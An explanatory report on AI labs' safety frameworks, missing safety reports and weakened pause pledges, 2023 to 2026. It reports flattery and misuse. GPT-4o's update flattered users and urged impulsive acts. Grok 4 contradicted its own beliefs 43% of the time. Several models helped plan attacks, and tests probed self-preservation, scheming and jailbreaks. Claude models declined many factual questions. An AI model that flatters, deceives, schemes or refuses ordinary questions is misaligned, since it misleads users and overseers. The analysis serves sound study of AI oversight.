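| Cohere | February 2025 | Thresholds, release safeguards, conditions for halting release or development, test methods and timing |

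METR drew up the list from the first three frameworks, so those three were bound to contain everything on it. The other frameworks are better evidence of which practices spread. All 12 companies said they would update their policies, which is an easy commitment to make, but only seven set conditions for halting development.

Companies that included the same element often meant different things by it. Under OpenAI's first version, the company could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower on a four-step scale. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might pass because a rival's product already helped attackers as much. Meta also left out the danger of AI automating AI research, which the first three labs all covered.

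### Why the frameworks spread

Anthropic attributes the spread of these practices to competition. When it announced its policy, it hoped that other labs would adopt the same standard and create a "race to the top". In this account, a frontier lab would show that safety and commercial success are compatible, and customers would then expect the same of its rivals.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's closest rivals, published frameworks with the same basic structure within three and eight months of Anthropic's. That fits reasonably well with the practice spreading from Anthropic to its rivals. But METR had already proposed such frameworks, so all three labs may have taken the idea from METR.

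Summits explain the later dates much better than market pressure does. Google DeepMind published just before Seoul, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere all published in the month of the Paris deadline. Those five have different products and customers, so the market is unlikely to have pushed them all to act in the same few weeks.

The governments, however, asked for something three labs already had. Stelling and colleagues, who graded the policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that once one company makes a commitment, others can't easily call it impractical. Anthropic may have influenced other labs this way even if none ever lost a customer to it.

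People also carried ideas between labs when they changed jobs. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark were among the seven people who wrote the original GPT-2 announcement, and they later co-founded Anthropic. They had already withheld a model, so Anthropic didn't need to learn caution from a competitor. This helps to explain why Anthropic and OpenAI had similar views on release, but not why Meta eventually came to share them. Moves between companies can also spread impatience. Several leading Google researchers left for start-ups in 2022, and some of those who stayed were frustrated at how little the company shipped.

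*Two Anthropics*, a 2026 blog post, argues that large labs facing similar regulatory pressure may have developed similar policies in parallel, and that the race-to-the-top claim is hard to falsify. A lab that expects a law has good reason to write a standard it finds acceptable before legislators impose one. But the whole industry could see regulation coming, so this doesn't explain why Anthropic adopted its policy in 2023 and Meta in 2025.

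If competition for customers or recruits rewarded stronger frameworks, labs should have copied each other's best provisions even when no government required it. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%.

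The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Banks have appointed such executives for decades, so technical difficulty can't have stopped the others. More likely, they didn't want to limit their leaders' freedom to decide, and nobody outside penalized them for keeping it.

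On this evidence, Anthropic's example probably influenced its closest rivals, and the summits prompted most of the later adoption. Labs copied the form of a framework much more readily than its most demanding parts, and some later weakened their commitments.

### Adler's objection

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition can make AI safer in some respects. When a chatbot becomes unreliable, customers complain, and once one lab fixes the fault, its rivals have to fix theirs. But he objected in *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025 that a race to the top doesn't get every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices, or to do so in time. Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. Adler wants governments to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices for all developers.

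The delay mattered because Meta released its Llama 3 models during those 17 months and let anyone download them. A company can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Meta did assess biological risks without a framework, but it had not told outsiders what result would have stopped the release.

A hypothetical case shows how both sides can be right. Suppose that each of five labs has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If four of them follow a good example and each cut their risk to 0.1%, the combined risk falls from about 5% to 1.4%. The fifth lab then accounts for about 70% of the remaining risk, and the other four can do almost nothing about that share by improving themselves.

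Anthropic's argument is about the first part of that calculation, and the company doesn't appear to have claimed that a race to the top would be enough by itself. Adler's argument is about the fifth lab, and it is stronger the more similar the labs' models are in capability, since a laggard with a weak model can do less harm. It is also stronger for harms to third parties, because customers have little reason to punish a lab for those. His argument doesn't settle whether legislators could have set a sensible minimum in 2023, before any lab had tried writing one.

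### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had already made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies agreed to protect unreleased models from theft, publish safety results, and have both their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behavior. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the company's existing best, and they would apply until regulation replaced them.

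*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published by Wang, Huang and colleagues in August 2025, was the first comprehensive check. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

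The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple, which had only five months, scored 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%.

Companies did best on the promises that were easiest to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they also do in advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitment, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting models from theft, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but only the lower figure is consistent with the companies' individual scores.) The highest average, 92% for labeling AI-generated sound and images, is misleading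 because half of the companies made no models that generate sound or images and mostly got the points automatically.

A company could score low without having broken its commitments, because only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. A high score is also weak evidence that a company kept its commitments. Google got credit for building safety assessments into its launch process, but the dispute over Bard had been about whether such an assessment could stop a launch, which a published document can't settle.

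The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because nobody had scored the companies before they signed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven scored higher because their practices already fit the commitments. They recommend that companies making such commitments publish a report six months later on what they have done, so that outsiders can judge whether the companies would have done it anyway.

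## Missing safety reports and faults exposed after release, 2025

In 2025, outsiders noticed that Google, OpenAI and xAI had released models without a safety report, and users found a fault in ChatGPT that OpenAI's tests had missed. The labs acted within days on faults that users could see, but took three to six weeks to publish anything when a report was missing, and what they published first was sometimes incomplete.

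### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it its most capable model, but published no system card. It had promised governments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 that it would report on the safety of such models. Within days, the newsletter Transformer called the release one of the "most irresponsible in recent memory", arguing that without a card nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

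On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published one. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google also hadn't answered when they asked whether government institutes in Britain or the United States had tested the model. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the system card.

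Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card listed dangerous-capability tests among the company's evaluations but gave none of their results. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that either Google hadn't finished testing or it had decided to hold back the results until it released the model to all its users. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a more detailed technical report would follow when the model was no longer a "preview".

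By 9 May, Google had expanded the card to 17 pages and added the missing results. This version corrected a chart that wasn't in the April card, so Google must have published some of the results in between. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below every limit in Google's safety framework, but it passed an alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, which Google sets well below the limit as an early warning. Google responded with a plan to test its models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. That would be a change in conduct, but the test result was enough reason to make it, even without outside criticism.

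Google also changed some wording between the two cards, which slightly supports Bankston's first explanation. In April it wrote that it had run its evaluations "prior to release". In May it dropped those words and wrote that tests of an older model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach the limits. It may have rewritten the passage only because the card now covered two versions of the model. But if it had finished the dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 before launch, it would have had little need to rely on Gemini 2.0.

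Under its framework, if a model stays below the alert thresholds, Google assumes that anything it builds before the next round of tests will stay below the limits. Google may therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing these tests without breaking its own standard.

Google also changed some of the safety scores for the version it had already released in March. In April, it reported that this version's rate of rule-breaking answers about images was 4.2 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. In May, it put the improvement at 0.8 points. For text, the reported improvement rose from 3.6 points to 7. Google said the new figures weren't comparable with the old ones because it had improved its tests. Outsiders couldn't check which set was more accurate.

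Google appears to have published the longer report in late June (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of violating its Seoul commitments. The signatories wanted Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. This definition of deployment mattered because Google had tied its full report to the end of the preview, after months of public use.

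Google replied on 29 August that it was meeting its public commitments. It also said that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, which it had not confirmed when reporters asked in April. The letter seems to have prompted this one new disclosure. But Google gave no dates, so it remained unclear whether the institute had tested the model before its release.

Google released its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, on 18 November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the same date for the model's card, so this time a report was available on release day. The page lists only the latest revision of each card, so the date it gives for Gemini 4 Argon, 13 October 2026, doesn't by itself show what was public when that model came out.

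The change from a 22-day delay to none is probably the best evidence that criticism improved Google's disclosure, since journalists and parliamentarians had complained about the delay. New laws in Europe and California that require publication could instead explain the change.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would publish no safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". The company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. OpenAI released those two models later the same week with a safety report.

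This argument has some merit. The White House commitments cover only models more powerful than the existing best, and a weaker model is unlikely to give an attacker abilities that a stronger one doesn't. But a release standard also covers safeguards, and a less capable model may be more willing to help with a dangerous request. Kahn and Nolan also noted that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had found to pose some risks, though not enough to block its release. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether the newer model's risks were high enough to block its release.

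Outsiders soon found signs of weaker safeguards. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. It concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse, CyberScoop reported. This is fairly weak evidence, because SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding faults and the figure combines misuse with harmless digressions. Anthropic's tests that summer, described below, also suggested weaker safeguards.

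On 14 May, 30 days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a website that included results for the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. The hub covers how often models make things up, how likely they are to produce harmful content and how easily users can get around their safeguards. OpenAI described it as a subset of its safety results. Those measures would have helped check SplxAI's finding, but they don't show whether GPT-4.1 could help somebody build a weapon.

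Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presents the hub as a response to claims that OpenAI wasn't taking safety seriously. That may be right, but it is hard to know which claims prompted it. Twelve days earlier, after the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI had promised to communicate more proactively about its models, and it gave much the same reason for the hub. The hub may therefore have been a response more to the trouble with GPT-4o than to complaints about GPT-4.1.

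A year later, OpenAI published a separate card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a version of GPT-5.5 built for quick answers. The company could have used its GPT-4.1 reasoning to argue that this model didn't need one.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users quickly found that the model agreed with almost anything they told it, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that besides flattering users, the model fueled their anger, reinforced their negative emotions and urged them to act on impulse.

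Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The fault probably arose in training, when OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures, called reward signals, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69, but at 40% the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial combined to make the model flatter users.

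The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

On 2 May, OpenAI announced six changes:

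- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only a tester's judgment and user ratings looked good.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would improve its automated tests and user trials.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow its published principles for their behavior.
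- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to the process.

Blocking a launch over behavior is a change to the release standard. Until then, the tests that could stop a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used measures of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Outsiders can't easily check whether the company keeps this promise, because testers' doubts aren't made public, but there are some signs that it has. OpenAI published its first evaluations of sycophancy with GPT-5 that August, and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it cited the model's behavior.

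It is less clear how much public criticism contributed to the withdrawal. OpenAI was monitoring the update itself, and its own data and its users' complaints reached it over the same weekend. It might have withdrawn the update without public criticism, since a chatbot that people can't trust is a commercial problem as well as a safety one. Criticism may have had more effect on OpenAI's explanation. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, was much shorter than the detailed one that followed. The software developer Simon Willison criticized the first as "relatively thin" and welcomed the second, comparing it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). OpenAI may have been preparing the longer account anyway.

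This case complicates the idea that customers make labs more careful. Users' ratings helped create the fault, and OpenAI then released the model because users had rated it well. Users noticed the problem only after many more of them had the model and could compare its answers.

### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. The day before, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk's team didn't mention the episode during the hour-long launch demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

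Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a safety report for Grok 4 "reckless" and said it broke with other major labs' practice. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him asking which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

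Marks worked for Anthropic, a competitor that stands to gain if customers think xAI is careless. His motive hardly matters here, because anyone could confirm that there was no card. His expertise was more useful for knowing what to ask than for confirming the answer. Willison had also noticed the missing card, and warned that xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok.

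xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch. It largely answers Marks's first question. Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests that xAI put to it directly, but it completed 14% of the malicious tasks in a test of AI agents. In a test of honesty with 1,000 questions, xAI first gave the model a reason to lie and then asked separately what it believed. Grok 4 contradicted its own beliefs 43% of the time, even though xAI had instructed it to be honest.

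Without its safeguards, the model scored 60% to 71% on questions about laboratory work with viruses, depending on the version, compared with about 22% for human experts. xAI therefore used filters to block requests for help with biological weapons, and judged the overall risk of misuse to be low with the filters in place.

Marks had asked about safeguards. The card describes those in place when xAI wrote it but does not say when xAI added the filters, so they may have been there on 9 July or been added during the following six weeks. Marks would have had to take xAI's word on whether it had tested the model properly, because the company wrote many of the test questions itself and used another AI model to grade the answers.

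xAI dealt with the faults that users could see much faster. People found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own view on politics, and that it sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler" after finding the joke online. By 17 July, eight days after launch at most, xAI had changed the model's instructions and published the details. Editing instructions is quicker than writing a report, which accounts for some of the difference. But if xAI had already run the tests, as Hendrycks said, it could surely have published the results in less than six weeks.

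Marks's criticism may have helped persuade xAI to publish the card, but xAI also had a legal reason to do so. European rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and xAI specified that its results covered the versions available in the EU.

After August, xAI published model cards more promptly. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, states that the company tested the model before release, which it hadn't stated for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 17 November, the day that model launched. But Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4 on the set of harmful requests that xAI reused, answering between 5% and 7% of them, while Grok 4 answered almost none. Some of that rise may come from a difference in test setup, since xAI gave Grok 4 its safety instructions first and describes the later results as those of the underlying model.

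A clearer failure came within weeks of the Grok 4 card, when xAI announced a model that exceeded its own limit for dishonesty. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, the company's new framework set a limit of 50% on the honesty test. A week after publishing it, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had given dishonest answers 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be sensible reasons to accept the risk, but the limit still didn't stop a release the first time it could have. People outside xAI could notice this only because the figures were published.

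xAI still publishes safety results, though they have become a smaller part of its cards' stated purpose. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is intended mainly to detail the model's capabilities and where it is most useful. Five days after publishing xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company corrected several results, including those on honesty and self-harm.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

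In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could test the models rather than the filters. To avoid misunderstandings, they exchanged their findings before publishing them on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic used one AI to hold long simulated conversations with each model and another to grade the model's behavior. It looked for sycophancy, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help with harmful requests, among other things.

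Anthropic's researchers judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as their own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, often cooperating with clearly dangerous requests, such as for advice on planning terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged it. In most cases the simulated user only had to ask. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were especially likely to end up encouraging a user's delusions.

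These findings make OpenAI's decision not to publish a report on GPT-4.1 harder to defend. The model was less capable than o3, as OpenAI had argued, but it was also easier to misuse. Bowman and colleagues didn't test the filters in OpenAI's products, which might have stopped many of these requests.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were slightly better than o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of factual questions when they couldn't look anything up. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made more things up. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best.

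Automated grading can make safety comparisons between models misleading, as one OpenAI jailbreak test showed. OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The grader scored the Claude models slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but when staff read the answers, they found that most of the gap came from the grader marking some careful, harmless replies as failures. A public scorecard that relied on the same grader would have overstated the lead of o3 and o4-mini.

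Neither company announced that it had changed a model or a release standard because of the exercise. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the testing ended, so most of the work on it must have come earlier. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models and improved its testing tools. Better tools could affect later release decisions, but neither company gave an example.

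Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models after they were already public, too late to affect their release. A poor result carried no penalty, and each company had reason to be polite because the other was evaluating its models in return. Even so, both reported areas in which the other's models did better, and Anthropic found a serious weakness that OpenAI had not described in any system card for GPT-4.1. Rivals can evidently find such faults, but they would have more influence on release standards if they tested models before launch and the developer had to respond to the results.

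### How quickly the labs responded

The table counts days from each model's release or, for GPT-4o, from the start of the update.

| Case | Who exposed it | Days to response | Disclosure | Commitment | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: no card | Journalists and policy experts, later parliamentarians | 22 for a short card, at most 45 for dangerous-capability results | Card on release day for Gemini 3 Pro | No new promise on when to publish | More frequent cyber testing planned, because of Google's own results |
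| GPT-4.1: no report | Journalists and policy experts | 30 | Some results on a new website | None known | None known |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | Users and OpenAI's own monitoring | 3 for new instructions, 4 for withdrawal | Detailed account after 8 days | Bad behavior can block a launch | Update withdrawn, sycophancy tests added |
| Grok 4: no card | Journalists, an Anthropic researcher | 42 | Card, then prompter cards for later models | New framework | Released a model that exceeded the framework's honesty limit |
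| Grok 4: searches for Musk's views and "MechaHitler" | Users | At most 8 | New instructions published | None known | Instructions changed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic cross-tests | Each other | No fix announced | Both sets of results published | None known | Anthropic improved its testing tools |

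## How published commitments weakened under competition, April 2025 to July 2026

On 15 April 2025, a day after releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to allow itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

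### Letting rivals set the baseline

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for relaxing safeguards in response to a rival's release. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has changed the risks, conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to them, tell the public about the change, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

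Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, found similar provisions at five other companies (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025). Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world.

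In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but it can still lower the security around a model if public models with weaker security are at least as capable. Microsoft and Amazon, like Meta, judge a new model partly by what it adds to the tools people already have.

OpenAI was therefore the last of the six. Competition may have pushed it to add the clause, but the idea is as old as safety frameworks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes METR's first post on the subject, from 2023. METR suggested that a cautious lab might carry on if others were taking unacceptable risks and the lab had tried everything else, provided it told its staff, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

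Williams and colleagues break the intuitive case for such a clause into three steps and argue that a lab can go wrong at each. The case is that if a terrorist can already get help from a rival's model, a lab that keeps strict safeguards on its own model accepts their drawbacks but protects hardly anyone.

The lab must first establish that the rival's model is dangerous. Labs struggle to do this even for their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a lab may have to rely on public statements that are incomplete or exaggerated.

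The lab must then show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. It can easily underestimate them, because labs keep some safeguards secret and can get the same protection from different techniques.

Finally, the lab must show that relaxing its safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. For deliberate misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the third unlikely. The claim is harder to support for accidents, because the harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it. For loss of control, if one system has a 1% chance of escaping, adding a second with the same chance roughly doubles the risk.

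A lab under pressure to ship has reason to overrate its rival's model and underrate its rival's safeguards. Both errors favor relaxing the lab's own safeguards, so they probably don't cancel out.

Risk can build up even when each lab correctly judges that its own decision adds little. In an invented example, five labs together create a 1% risk of disaster each year, and each lab considers a one-tenth increase in that risk too small to matter. The first lab relaxes its safeguards, which raises the total to 1.1%. The second then raises the new total by a tenth, and so on. The risk reaches 1.6% once all five have done this and 2.6% after a second round, though no single decision raised it by more than a tenth. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster version, in which one careless lab gives all the others grounds to relax at once.

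OpenAI's conditions would slow this down. Since it must stay stricter than its rival, it can't become the least careful lab, but it could still relax its safeguards most of the way to the rival's level. The duty to tell the public probably restrains it more, because an announcement invites criticism. Lawsuits are also a deterrent, since a lab that guarded against a known risk and later weakened the safeguard could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

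### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy required the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, removed that language.

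Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, but weakened its promises about future models. For example, it had committed to protecting its most dangerous future models from theft by state-backed hackers, and now only recommends that the whole industry do so. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals' safeguards lagged behind. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

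Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and clearly no competitor will, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as its lead lasts.
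- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, it will make a "significant effort" to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises requires a delay when several labs are close together and one is careless, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The second promise also depends on knowing how careful every rival is. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information, so outside evaluators who could supply it would make the promise worth more.

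The new policy adds three kinds of disclosure. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its public models and from any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report if Anthropic's case rests largely on rivals being just as dangerous. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but doesn't promise to meet. Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

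### The reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but even a long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. The US government had turned its attention from safety to competitiveness. A single company may also be unable to build the safeguards that the policy would eventually have required. RAND, a research institute, considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

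In the policy, Anthropic blames a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, disagrees with part of this. He does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. In Askell and colleagues' model, no amount of trust would persuade such a company to hold back. If Karnofsky is right, better information about rivals would not make the pause commitment workable, and only regulation could.

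A lab that has promised to pause if a model is dangerous can avoid the pause by deciding that the model isn't dangerous yet. Karnofsky also described how Anthropic's old promise affected its judgments. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the company might have had to stop training. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models were not that capable, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

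But the same post has some of the better evidence that a published standard can change what a lab does. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's filters against weapons requests resist jailbreaks better than they would have without the policy. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate to build them, and a public goal backed by leadership made the work harder to neglect. When colleagues have proposed loosening the filters, he has often heard someone point out that they would have to explain the change in their next published update. Karnofsky is describing his own project, but he is frank about its failures and unsure whether the filters were worth the effort.

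Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since version 3.0. In April it added that it might pause in situations its competitor commitments don't cover, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The addition about pausing came five weeks after version 3.0, so it may have been a response to critics, but Anthropic called it a clarification. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but outsiders could not show that it had failed to consider this.

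Version 3.4 also reduced employees' access to Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to share the complete reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises them a lightly redacted version and guarantees the full text to at least 200 people, because it thinks some details are too sensitive for a growing company. Fewer employees will be able to check what the public version leaves out, though 200 is still a large number of people who could object. Anthropic also has to disclose each cut it makes in the public version.

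### Honest revision or moving goalposts

Williams and Freund, who had both worked on GovAI's critique of competitor clauses, disliked version 3.0 at first but later became more positive. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and follow through, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use its escape clause when the time came, which would give it a reason to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else.

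They still saw drawbacks. The old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. If Anthropic admits to an unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then justifies the release, it won't get the same reaction. In the rule for delaying a release, the promise increased R, which is what a lab loses if outsiders expose a fault, because the outsiders would also have exposed a broken promise. Williams and Freund also worried that Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework" and that other labs would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

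The July 2026 AI Safety Index panel was harsher. The Future of Life Institute's summary quotes reviewers who called the retreat from pause pledges "moving goalposts" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". They advised Anthropic to reverse the change, which version 3.4 does not do. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

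Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several prominent panelists share its concerns. Karnofsky, Williams and Freund also take those risks seriously, so different views of the danger from AI can't explain this disagreement, although someone who thinks the risks are smaller might not mind the change.

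They mainly disagree about what the old promise was worth. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and the escape clause meant it had never quite promised to. If they are right, Anthropic gave up little except a misleading impression. Russell assumes in his criticism that the companies had bound themselves to something. It is no longer possible to find out whether Anthropic would have paused, but Karnofsky's account suggests that the promise was affecting decisions in both good and bad ways before any model triggered it, and that a promise can make a lab build safeguards earlier even if the lab would eventually break it.

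Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey of companies was already influencing their internal discussions, but it evidently did not stop the retreat from commitments to pause.

### What app users rewarded

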